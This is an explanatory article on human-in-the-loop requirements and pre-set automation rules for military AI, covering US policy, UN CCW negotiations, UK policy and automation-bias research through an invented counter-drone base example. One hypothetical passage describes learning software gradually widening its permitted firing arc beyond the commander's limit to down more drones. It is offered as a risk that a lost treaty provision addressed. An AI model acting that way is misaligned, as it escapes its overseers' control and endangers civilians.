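# Human-in-the-loop requirements for military AI and automation rules set in advance

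## What the two demands mean

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to find, track and sometimes attack targets, and for support work such as supply and maintenance. Proposals for controlling it usually contain two demands. The first is that a human stay in the loop, so that the system cannot use force until a person approves that particular attack. The second is that people write down in advance what the system may do by itself, and use those criteria to judge whether it is fit to deploy.

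Both demands appear in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapon systems, weapons that select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), lists the parts of that year's draft that states should keep. These include requirements for human judgement and control and, in separate paragraphs, for testing and evaluating the weapons in realistic and variable conditions. The draft is not yet binding. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the treaty's members agreed in November 2026 to continue working for two more years, rather than start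 the binding negotiations that many countries wanted.

The two demands are separate safeguards because they require human judgement at different times. A person who approves a shot decides at the moment of force, with a particular object on the screen and whatever is around it. Rules are written weeks or months earlier, when there is time to argue and consult lawyers but no actual target to look at. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, illustrates the difference with an example in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). He notes that people can settle in advance that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets and still not know whether what a sensor has just detected is a launcher or an ice-cream van.

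Diplomats have run into the same difference. The UN draft text of December 2025 requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a bulletin that follows the talks, reports that the chair asked whether people can exercise such control indirectly, for instance before the system selects its target. If they can, rules written beforehand might count as the required human control; otherwise, such rules are at best an addition to it.

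In this invented example, a supply base lies beside a public road. After several drone attacks, the army installs a counter-drone system with a radar, a camera, software that classifies what they detect, and a gun that can bring down small aircraft. Lorries, buses and cyclists use the road all day. Hobbyists, a farmer inspecting his fields and the base's own troops all fly drones in the area. A drone detected 1.5 kilometres away and approaching at 30 metres a second arrives in 50 seconds. The base commander must decide what the system may do alone, when it needs approval from the guard at the console, and what it must never do.

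### One engagement, step by step

An engagement is the use of force by a weapon against one target. Military doctrine divides it into steps. For targets that appear without warning, NATO forces find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes this sequence as a compressed form of a much slower planning process. For a drone heading towards the base, six simpler steps are enough: detect, identify, select, decide, fire and assess.

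First, the radar detects something in the air. People contribute to this step mostly beforehand, by choosing where the radar points and how faint an echo counts as a detection. Next, the object has to be identified. The guard can look at the camera picture, or the software can compare the object's size, speed and radio signals with a stored profile and report a match once its confidence passes a threshold. Selection then makes one of the objects in view the target, which matters if three drones arrive together and the gun can turn to only one. The decision that follows is whether to use force against that target now, when a bus, for example, may be passing underneath. If the decision is to use force, the gun aims and fires. The last step is to assess whether the drone is down, whether it needs a second burst, and where the rounds and the wreckage landed.

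A person can be involved at any of these points, or at none. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that entered service with the US Navy in 1980, needs no operator input from searching for a threat to confirming its destruction, as Sari notes. The operator's role is outside that sequence, in turning the automatic mode on. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the rewriting of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that an operator can do this when too many missiles are coming at a ship, and the gun then engages them by itself.

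Even with weapons like these, people do part of the targeting in advance. Israel's Harpy is a munition that circles over an area, listens for radar emissions and dives on a hostile radar. Before launch, people judge that active enemy radars are military objectives, assemble a library of their signatures, and set how confident a match must be. The Harpy then finds the particular radar, and breaks off if the radar stops emitting. Sari concludes that neither identification nor selection is ever wholly automated. He prefers to ask which targeting tasks people perform before activation and which they leave to the machine afterwards. That question is more useful than whether a weapon "is" autonomous, because it can be applied to each step in the operation of the base's gun.

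### In, on and out of the loop

Three common phrases describe a person's role when a weapon is about to fire. With a human in the loop, the system cannot use force until a person approves that engagement, so the guard presses a button for every drone. With a human on the loop, the system can use force by itself while a person watches and can stop it, so the guard has an abort button instead of an approval button. With a human out of the loop, no person approves or supervises the engagement, so the gun can operate overnight with nobody at the console.

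The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) treats the difference between "on" and "out of" the loop as one of degree. Its example is a sentry gun that fires at anything moving within an area. The commander can switch the gun off, but the entry still places it out of the loop, because a person's ability to monitor such a weapon and react falls so far behind the machine's. That seems right, and it matters for the base. If the gun fires three seconds after the software has classified a drone, the abort button helps only if a tired guard can notice what is happening, understand it and press the button in that time.

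People who use the phrase "in the loop" rarely say which loop they mean. The phrase does not appear in formal British doctrine, according to Principles into Practice's *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, a training card produced with the UK's defence science laboratory. The card defines the phrase more strictly than usual, requiring human input at every stage and not only when the attack is approved. To show how the phrase's meaning can shift, it uses the example of an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. The pilot finds an aircraft on radar, judges it hostile and launches. The missile flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar, picks up the aircraft and works out the intercept. A human is in the loop if the loop includes the launch, but not if it covers only the guidance.

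The answer can also change during an attack. Horowitz describes Ukrainian drones that a pilot steers over a radio link until Russian jamming cuts it, perhaps in the last kilometre. Some of them can then continue to the target on their own, using a trained algorithm and possibly a library of permitted targets. The pilot controlled most of the flight, but whether he approved what the drone struck depends on how much he had decided before he lost the link.

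### Four functions, each with its own level

Engineers faced this problem long before the current debate about weapons. An early and still influential scale by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank ranked automation on ten levels, from a machine that gives no help to one that acts without any human input. But a single scale assigns one level to the whole system, and most systems automate some tasks heavily and others hardly at all. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits the work into four functions, each with its own level. The table applies these functions to the base.

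| Function | Little automation | Full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The guard scans the sky with binoculars | Radar and camera search and track by themselves |
| Analysing it | The guard judges from the picture what the object is | Software classifies the object and predicts its path |
| Choosing an action | The guard works out whether to fire, and at what | Software picks the target and the response |
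| Acting | The guard aims and fires | The gun aims and fires by itself |

The ten levels fit the choice of action most closely. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 2 the machine offers a full set of options, at level 3 a short list, and at level 4 a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. At level 7 it acts and always reports afterwards, at level 8 it reports only on request, at level 9 only when its program calls for a report, and at level 10 not at all.

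Level 5 is the usual meaning of "human in the loop," and level 6 is a human on the loop. Level 7 is hard to place because a guard who learns of a shot only after the gun has fired cannot stop that engagement, though he may be able to stop the next one.

The scheme shows that "in the loop" usually describes only the choice of action. Suppose the base's radar picks up 200 objects in a day and the software discards 190 of them as birds or known traffic. The guard then approves or rejects the remaining ten, each shown as a small picture with the label "hostile drone" and a percentage. He is in the loop for every shot, but the machine has done nearly all the gathering and analysing, and he has no independent view of the sky to check its label against. Parasuraman and his co-authors stress that automation changes what people do and does not merely replace them. Here, a guard who used to watch for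 aircraft now checks a classifier's output. People in that position tend to accept the output with too little checking, a habit psychologists call automation bias.

### Weapons and the software that advises

A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets or actions and leaves the decision to a person. Sari's examples include Project Maven, a US programme that detects and classifies objects in video and satellite imagery, and Israel's Habsora, which reportedly cross-checks telephone, image and location data to suggest targets. Neither system produces a physical effect, and at least one human decision comes between its output and any use of force. Sari allows that some systems leave the operator free to decide, while others may reduce the operator's role to confirming what the software has found.

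An autonomous weapon system applies the force itself. It need not contain any AI. Many armed drones do not qualify, because a remote pilot chooses the target and fires. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) draws the distinction by whether sensor processing or human input selects the target. States in the UN talks have argued over which verbs belong in the definition. They dropped "identify" from "identify, select and engage" in May 2025 and restored it that December.

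Another clause in the same draft matters more to anyone who hopes to rely on rules set in advance. Under the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), a system still counts as autonomous if a human operator has set the parameters of its targets, so writing careful rules for the base's gun does not stop it from being an autonomous weapon. On Sari's reading of the later draft of June 2026, the gun would fall outside the definition if a person chose the specific target.

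At the base, a decision-support system and an autonomous weapon may share almost all of their parts. The radar, camera and classifier that feed the guard's screen are decision support as long as the gun fires only when he presses the button. If an engineer changes one setting so that a classified drone triggers the gun directly, the same equipment becomes an autonomous weapon, and the law on weapons applies to all of it. After the change, the gun fires even when the classifier has wrongly labelled something a drone, an error the guard might have caught before.

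### The legal terms

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, covers autonomous weapons even without a new treaty. Three of its rules come up constantly. Distinction means attackers may direct force only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality means they may not launch an attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Precautions in attack means they must do everything feasible to check what the target is and spare civilians.

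At the base's perimeter, distinction depends on whether the drone belongs to the enemy or to the farmer. Proportionality depends on what is beneath and behind the drone, since rounds that miss it still come down. Sari argues that nobody can weigh proportionality without knowing the actual target and its surroundings, which are known only after activation if the weapon selects its own targets. The ICRC holds that people must make this judgement before they activate the weapon, and must limit its use tightly enough to make that possible.

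Rules of engagement are a commander's orders on when and how force may be used, and they are usually stricter than the law. For example, the law might permit a shot across the road at a drone about to hit the fuel store if the risk to traffic is small by comparison, but the commander can still forbid any fire across the road in daylight. An automation rule turns such an order into a condition, written in advance, that fixes when the machine may act by itself, when it must get a person's approval and when it must not act. The same order must be spelled out in more detail for the gun than for a guard. If a bus breaks down at night under the drone's path, a guard who sees it can hold fire without an order about buses, but the gun will hold fire only if its rules cover stopped vehicles and it has a sensor that can detect them.

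## What existing policies require of the human

If the supply base belonged to the US Army, the main American policy on autonomous weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, would not require the guard to approve each shot. The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and updated it in January 2023. It requires designers to build weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". It does not contain the words "human in the loop". Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, writes that the omission was intentional, and that Pentagon officials, think tanks and world leaders still cite a requirement that does not exist.

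### The American directive

The directive binds only the US defence department. Its scope clause, which the Washington think tank CNAS (2023) published with commentary, covers the military departments, the Joint Staff and the combatant commands, and every stage from design to use. The directive applies to autonomous weapons and to semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that a person has selected. It does not apply to mines, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons. Targeting software such as Project Maven therefore falls outside it, even when its suggestions strongly influence the person who decides.

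Most of the argument is about the word "appropriate". In an August 2018 paper, the US government explained that the appropriate level of human judgement is not fixed and can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. Human judgement means that people decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, with due care and in line with the law of war and the rules of engagement. It does not require manual control. A more concrete condition is that a weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or get further input from an operator.

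The directive doesn't prohibit any type of weapon. Some autonomous weapons need two extra reviews by senior officials, but systems that defend bases and ships are exempt, so the gun at the supply base would need only the checks that any weapon goes through. Horowitz says that people misread the original directive. Advocacy groups seemed to think the Pentagon was stockpiling killer robots, while many people in the Pentagon believed that the directive banned autonomous weapons.

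Horowitz illustrates what counts as human judgement with a future version of the uncrewed aircraft that the US Air Force is developing to fly alongside piloted jets. In his example, a commander authorises the aircraft to attack enemy bombers in an active war zone, and they then find the bombers and launch missiles without a person approving each shot. Horowitz regards the commander's authorisation as the required judgement and holds the commander responsible for the result. He would expect much closer oversight of an autonomous tank, because it could meet so many kinds of target and situation.

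Critics want a stricter standard, which they usually call "meaningful human control". In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch argued that control over force is meaningful only if the people responsible can adequately predict, trace and explain what a weapon does. Horowitz replies that the phrase implies more supervision than many precision-guided weapons in service receive, let alone unguided ones.

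His reply works against a demand for constant supervision, since nobody can call back an artillery shell, but it is weaker against a demand that a person choose each target. A pilot who fires an air-to-air missile today has usually found a particular aircraft and judged it hostile, whereas the commander in Horowitz's example has approved only a description, "enemy bombers". The directive leaves open whether approving a description is enough. It sets no minimum level of judgement, and the department that wants the weapon also decides what level is appropriate. A base commander who requires a button press for every drone and one who leaves the gun in automatic mode all night might both comply with the directive.

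### The unpublished targeting doctrine

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures by which US forces decide what to fire at. The Pentagon did not publish it, and the latest public edition dates from 2018. Bloomberg saw the new edition, and its report, carried by NDTV, describes a new chapter on the future of targeting. The chapter calls current practice "human in the loop", meaning that a human initiates actions, and envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the human on the loop. Another passage suggests that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

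The word "may" describes a possible future and does not order anyone to hand over decisions. Elsewhere in the doctrine, commanders remain responsible for complying with the law of war and must avoid relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. The doctrine also states that AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and that the forces need unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it does not contain those guidelines and therefore, like the directive, sets no minimum.

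Asked about the change, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. Whether the first claim holds for a Phalanx in automatic mode depends on which decision counts as critical, because a human decides to switch that mode on but does not decide to fire at each missile. The second claim covers only AI, so it leaves out older automatic weapons that work without it. A year earlier, Horowitz had complained that statements of this kind confuse the person who authorises a mission with the person who approves a shot. He would rather officials speak of human responsibility for the use of force and stop using the phrase "in the loop".

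The directive is also under revision. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September, to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. The January 2023 version stays in force until a new one replaces it. Congress's recent defence acts do not set a level of human judgement, so a weaker directive would be lawful. But the Pentagon must notify the defence committees within 30 days if it changes the directive, and explain why. It must also report every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed, and tell Congress whenever it waives the senior reviews.

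### Nuclear weapons

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States commits to keeping a human "in the loop" for every step "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. People often wrongly assume that this commitment covers all weapons. Horowitz finds the phrase "in the loop" awkward even for nuclear weapons, but accepts it there because of their unique destructive power.

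The word "informing" extends the commitment beyond launching to the warnings and assessments that reach the president, so it covers gathering and analyzing information as well as choosing an action. But the review does not define "critical", so a planner could still argue that software which filters satellite data before an analyst sees it is not critical.

In the defence act for fiscal 2025, Congress also declared it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is narrower than the American commitment because it covers only the decision, and neither country agreed to any inspection.

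Some of these promises are easier to undo than others. A new administration can replace the previous one's posture review, although Horowitz still cited the 2022 commitment as US policy in May 2025, four months into Donald Trump's second term. The statement in the defence act stands unless Congress changes it. The agreement with China is a political declaration and does not legally bind either leader's successor. The strict rule is also easier to keep for nuclear weapons than for air defence, because a president may never have to make the decision, while the guard at the base might face three drones in a minute.

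### Who controls what in the United Nations text

Most states have no directive like the American one, which is partly why diplomats have spent more than a decade on a common text. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel for stopping a majority from opening treaty negotiations at the convention's review conference that year. In 2023 members gave a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) the smaller task of formulating elements of an instrument without deciding whether it would be binding. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, reported that it had spent 30 days in formal session over three years, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an unofficial automatic transcript. The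 group adopted its report on 4 September 2026, after stopping the clock to finish.

The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* treated "context-appropriate human judgement and control" as necessary to ensure that a weapon's use and effects complied with international law, but it did not require a person to approve each engagement. Under the draft, states "should" provide this judgement and control through measures including a responsible chain of command in which a human assesses the legal obligations, limits on how widely the weapon operates, and a way to deactivate it in time. A gun that fired at drones automatically could meet all of these conditions.

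In September 2026 the phrase was deliberately reordered to "control and human judgment". In the debate, recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Israel's delegate said that the old phrase encouraged people to read it as meaning ongoing human control over a weapon while it operates. Israel argued that people can also exercise judgement through the system's design, its operating parameters, the mission plan and the decision to activate it. Britain supported the change, arguing that human control is only one of the controls that lawful use may require. Canada and Greece preferred the old wording but were willing to accept the new.

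One proposal would have required people to remain able to act on their judgement throughout a system's operation. Singapore's delegate objected that constant control contradicts the idea of autonomy, and that in air defence, where threats arrive in seconds, a person is unlikely to be able to intervene meaningfully. The guard at the base's console faces the same difficulty.

Bangladesh's delegate feared the opposite result, that human involvement could become remote or procedural, because the draft under discussion allowed people to exercise control "directly or indirectly". Both delegates have a point. Singapore's objection shows why a text covering all autonomous weapons cannot require a human veto at every moment, but it does not follow that a decision made weeks earlier is as good as one made with the target in view.

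The ICRC, often considered one of the strictest parties, did not ask for constant supervision either. Its delegate said that humanitarian law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. On this point the ICRC is closer to Israel than the dispute over word order suggests. It disagrees more sharply with Canada over whether the listed measures are compulsory. The ICRC wanted all of them as a minimum, with only their details varying, while Canada's delegate said they were neither existing obligations nor a list that states must complete in full.

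After the adoption, Italy's delegate described the agreed control as exercised "directly or indirectly". If that is right, rules written beforehand can count towards it, but the text does not specify how much of the control may be indirect.

### What changed between December and September

Human Rights Watch called the September report "significantly watered down" and said that states including Russia and the United States had insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. Austria's delegate also complained of last-minute changes by a few delegations, without naming them. The table compares the December draft with what delegates and observers reported about the September text.

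| Subject | December 2025 | September 2026 | Who pressed for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" | Israel and Britain supported it; Israel, Russia and the US had opposed the old phrase in 2025 |
| Law that people must ensure compliance with | International law, in particular IHL | "International law applicable in armed conflict", as the chair summarised it | The US proposed a formula in line with the convention's preamble; Israel wanted IHL only |
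| Ethical considerations | Due regard for them | No reference | Russia and the US among others, according to Human Rights Watch |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account | No reference | Russia and the US among others, according to Human Rights Watch |
| Making, acquiring or transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL | States "shall refrain", with narrow exceptions | No paragraph | Delegations, which the chair did not name, that rejected "shall" |
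| A weapon's changes to its own mission parameters | No significant change without human intervention | Missing, according to France | No state named |

On 3 September, the chair deleted the paragraph on making and transferring such weapons and left the matter to possible later negotiations. He explained, according to the United Nations transcript for that day, that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounds like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have. Austria, Brazil and Belgium said they regretted the deletion. The remaining text deals mainly with how armed forces use a weapon and less with whether anyone should build or sell it.

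Accounts differ on how far the legal scope narrowed. Human Rights Watch says the final version refers only to humanitarian law, but the chair's phrase, "international law applicable in armed conflict", could include other rules. Panama and Bangladesh had wanted a broad reference that would include human rights law, for example.

The missing limit on a system's changes to its mission parameters matters more for rules set in advance. Suppose the base commander forbids the gun to fire across the road, but software that learns during use gradually widens the permitted arc because doing so brings down more drones. The commander's judgement then no longer governs what the gun does. The December draft included a provision that states should prevent this. Shortly before the adoption, Turkey's delegate still interpreted a paragraph 36(d) as allowing autonomous functions within mission parameters that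 a human had authorised. A week later, France listed limits on a system's changes to its parameters among the missing elements, so the provision may have been removed in the last hours before adoption.

Human Rights Watch also regretted the removal of predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. These terms had been removed once before. Human Rights Watch was asking for their return in January 2026, and the ICRC found them in the July draft. Their second removal is a problem for a text that accepts indirect control, because a commander who cannot predict how a weapon will apply a rule has little control over what it does. According to the chair, however, states kept a requirement that people be able to understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects.

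### Which weapons the text covers

Even a strict duty has little effect if few weapons fall under it. Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) examines the agreed definition of these systems. The December draft described a "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and other components. The September version refers to components "operating together", and to a system "capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target with loss of life and without intervention by its operator. Sari thinks this could cover parts of a wide network, such as a distant sensor that only sometimes passes data to a weapon. The chair maintained that the new wording means the same as the old.

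On the reference to loss of life, the chair stated for the record, in a United Nations transcript from the last day, that the test is what a system can do, not the purpose of its design. On that reading, the base's gun could qualify even though it shoots at drones, because it can kill a cyclist on the road.

States then disagreed about an exception for weapons that attack a specific target or a "specific group of targets" chosen by people. In the United Nations transcript of 31 August, Ireland called this a loophole because an operator's assessment of a target becomes less reliable the longer the weapon travels before striking. Bangladesh wanted the wording "a group of specific targets" instead, to make clear that a person had determined every member of the group. The chair kept the original wording but recorded a narrow reading, in which the people planning or carrying out the attack must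 themselves have determined the grouping, such as a particular formation, and a class of objects from which the system picks does not count. The exception could apply if the guard marks the three drones now on his screen, but the gun would still fall within the definition if it were instructed to fire at any small drone that crosses the fence.

### The November mandate and the positions behind it

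The review conference of November 2026 had to decide what to do with the text. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed negotiating a binding agreement, NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) reports. The members instead agreed on two more years of work, in which the experts are to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature. This decision creates no new duty for any commander. Some delegations had objected even to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, and the conference settled on "develop". Anews quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as saying that the possibility of a binding instrument is "still open".

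Head Topics' *UN states agree to develop rules on lethal autonomous weapons* reports that the United States opposed binding rules in November. It had already objected on legal grounds in 2025, when its delegates said that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" was a new term and not a requirement of humanitarian law. According to Reaching Critical Will, they also worried that combining several ideas in one standard would lead to different interpretations. After the September adoption, they praised the paragraphs on control and human judgement and asked for more meeting time, expert subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. This is consistent with the Pentagon's preference for a flexible standard that each military applies to its own weapons.

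Russia agrees that human control is important for complying with humanitarian law, but wants each state to choose the forms and methods of that control. Its delegate saw no convincing reason for extra restrictions and claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. Russia welcomed the September report and favoured continued discussion. In November, its objections to the rules of procedure forced the conference to cancel some formal meetings.

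China's position is harder to classify. In 2021 Human Rights Watch listed China among 40 countries calling for new law, with the note "on use only". Such a law would leave states free to develop the weapons. In September 2026 China's delegate supported continuing to develop rules within the convention and a next mandate acceptable to all, but did not say whether the rules should be binding.

Turkey joined the consensus with a detailed list of conditions. It has not joined Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains many of the rules on attacks and legal reviews, and it insisted that the word "must" in the text reflects only duties a state already has. It also said that the references to control and human judgement should not be read as requiring constant direct control, and it rejected using the group's work as a basis for a binding treaty. States that accepted the same text thus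 recorded different interpretations of it.

Supporters of a treaty answer that another round of discussion will not settle these disagreements. Austria wants humans to always remain in control and fears that a "myriad of national approaches" would weaken the law. South Africa also sought a clear negotiating mandate but warned against moving the talks out of the convention, because it includes the major military powers. Switzerland was willing to combine binding rules with political commitments. Human Rights Watch pointed out in 2021 that states could leave the consensus process, as they did for the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Leaving would allow a stricter text, but the countries most likely to build the weapons might not join.

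Many states support negotiations, but the figures measure different kinds of support. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour in September, 70 of them voting members of the convention. In November, about 100 states backed binding rules within a short time. In October, 163 states approved a General Assembly committee resolution that the ICRC cites as a call to negotiate an instrument, but that vote does not show that all 163 support any particular rule about the human role.

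The ICRC accepted the July draft as a sufficient basis for negotiations, even though it lacked rules the organisation considers essential, especially a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It regretted the November result as a missed opportunity. It argues for new law partly because police forces and armed groups may obtain anti-personnel autonomous weapons if armed forces acquire them, and international human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort.

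### Britain

Like American policy, British policy requires a human role but does not fix one level of involvement for all weapons. In a June 2022 policy paper, the Ministry of Defence stated that weapons which identify, select and attack targets must have "context-appropriate human involvement", though "involvement" is a looser word than "control". At the September talks, the British delegate explained the policy by saying that humanitarian law requires people to judge expected harm and military advantage, and that armed forces carry out those judgements through controls on the weapon, its users and where they use it. She argued that concentrating on one moment could mean missing controls applied earlier or later.

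Britain has been cautious about a treaty. *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, by the campaign group Article 36, criticises the government for not joining a 2025 statement that the draft was ready for negotiation. When asked in October 2024 whether they supported a treaty, ministers referred to the UN group's mandate. After the September 2026 adoption, Britain sought a new mandate that could "command broad support", which committed it to neither side. A British commander at the base would have to show that people were suitably involved, and could probably do so with either an approval button or well-chosen limits and an abort switch.

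### A condition set by a supplier

A company that sells AI to an army can set stricter rules than the army does. Anthropic, an American AI company, supplied tools for the Pentagon's classified networks, including for operations in Iran. It clashed with the Pentagon in 2026 because it insisted that humans make the final decision to use force. According to Bloomberg, the company said its technology was not yet reliable enough for what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called "fully autonomous weapons".

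This is closer to a human in the loop than anything in Directive 3000.09. If a human is already in the loop for every critical decision, it would seem to require little change from the Pentagon. One likely reason for the dispute is that the department, which expects in its own doctrine that AI will initiate actions, did not want a supplier to decide what it might do later. A developer may know better than a commander how its model fails, but a company answers to no electorate, and a commander needs to know that a tool will remain available during an operation.

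The condition is also a limited safeguard. "Not yet reliable enough" is a claim about current technology, so the company could later change its mind, and no one can say when the technology is reliable enough without a way to measure reliability. The condition also covers only the products of the company that sets it. If the base's classifier ran on Anthropic's model under such a condition, the guard would have to approve each shot, but the army could remove that requirement by buying a classifier from someone else.

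## How human approval works and where it fails

If the guard at the supply base has to approve every shot, what he can do between seeing the alert on his screen and pressing the button determines whether his approval prevents any mistakes.

His approval works as a check on the machine only if four conditions are met. He needs information that does not come from the software he is checking, and time to use it. He must be free to refuse. He must also know enough about drones and the software's weaknesses to recognise a bad label. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) argues for a similar list, without an experiment. It says that people must be able to reject an output without halting the work, and to see which model, data and rules produced it, because having a person somewhere in the process is not enough to preserve human authority.

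### When one of the four is missing

Without independent information, the guard can only repeat the classifier's label for a blur on his screen. A list of the day's announced flights would help him more than a more precise label, because the classifier does not have that list. *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool* (Cummings and Guerlain) gives a naval example. An officer choosing which missile to redirect may have heard from an intelligence agency that another target will probably appear soon. The algorithm that recommends a missile does not have this information.

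At the base, the camera's range and the drone's speed leave the guard little time to decide. If the camera gives a usable picture only within 600 metres, a drone flying at 30 metres a second leaves him 20 seconds, minus the time the gun needs to aim and fire. If three drones arrive together, he has less than seven seconds for each. By contrast, a planner reviewing a list of buildings to strike next week has a deadline set mostly by his own commanders, who could extend it.

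A guard may have the authority to refuse on paper but not in practice. If the base commander reprimands the guard for every drone that gets through and never asks about unnecessary shots, the guard will learn to approve. Distance from the target may also make refusal less likely. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) cites Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which an experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. When participants could see the victim, 70% refused, but only 35% did when he was out of sight. Cummings infers that the same effect applies to weapon consoles, which Milgram did not test.

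A reviewer with plenty of time and full authority will still miss errors he does not know to look for. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants Congress to regulate autonomous weapons, reports that when US forces used Project Maven's image recognition to follow refugees in Ukraine, it was of little use until engineers added images of Ukraine to its training data. The earlier training images came from the Middle East and Afghanistan. The system's labels looked confident, so an analyst who did not know this had little reason to doubt them. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends qualification standards for how well users understand these systems. But it also finds that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots, so training cannot fully make up for a poorly designed interface.

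### The arithmetic of review

One reviewer clears 180 items an hour at 20 seconds each, but only six at ten minutes each. An organisation that wants careful review therefore needs 30 times as many reviewers or must accept a thirtieth of the output.

If the machine is wrong on 10% of items, a reviewer who catches 80% of the errors leaves 2% of all items wrong, and one who catches 20% leaves 8%. Both have approved every item that went ahead, so a record of approvals would not show the difference.

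If the hurried reviewer also catches few errors, the two effects multiply. He approves about 14 wrong items an hour, while the careful reviewer approves one in roughly eight hours. Nobody has measured how much extra review time raises the share of errors caught in a real targeting system, and a reviewer who studies a blurry image for ten minutes may catch no more errors than one who looks at it for 20 seconds.

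The sums also leave out the fact that reviewers sometimes reject items the machine got right. If a reviewer wrongly rejects one in ten of the correct items, he loses 90 out of every 1,000 items reviewed. For a list of possible targets, that may do little harm because someone can look again tomorrow, but at the base each wrong rejection lets an attacking drone through.

### What experiments have found

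People who trust automation too much can make what psychologists call errors of commission, in which they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine gave no warning. Cummings reports that when Linda Skitka and colleagues asked people to watch a set of gauges while doing a tracking task, 39 out of 40 made errors of commission, although they could have checked the automated advice. The study is from 1999, and the participants were not soldiers and were not choosing targets.

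When the US Navy was developing a version of its Tomahawk cruise missile that an operator could redirect in flight, Cummings and Guerlain wanted to know whether software should recommend which missile to send. They gave 64 engineering students about an hour and a half of training and a printed table of missiles and targets. Each student chose a missile once with the software's ranking on the page and once without it. For half the students, the spoken briefing contained intelligence that made the top-ranked missile the wrong choice.

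The ranking made the students faster but not significantly more accurate. When it was wrong, they made significantly more mistakes than when it was right. In response, the designers removed the recommendation from the next prototype but kept the automation that finds all the missiles able to reach a target. The experiment was small and done on paper, but it tested the situation where a human check matters most, when the person has information the machine lacks.

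The largest experiment on a military task, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, Russia and China. Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide from its wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong. Some participants read that the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training", while others read that testing was still going on.

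People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, Horowitz and Kahn estimate that the rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. These rates show how much people relied on the AI but not how often it misled them, since some people may have replaced a wrong answer with a right one. A little familiarity may still be worse than none, which matters for an army that plans to give its guards a one-hour briefing.

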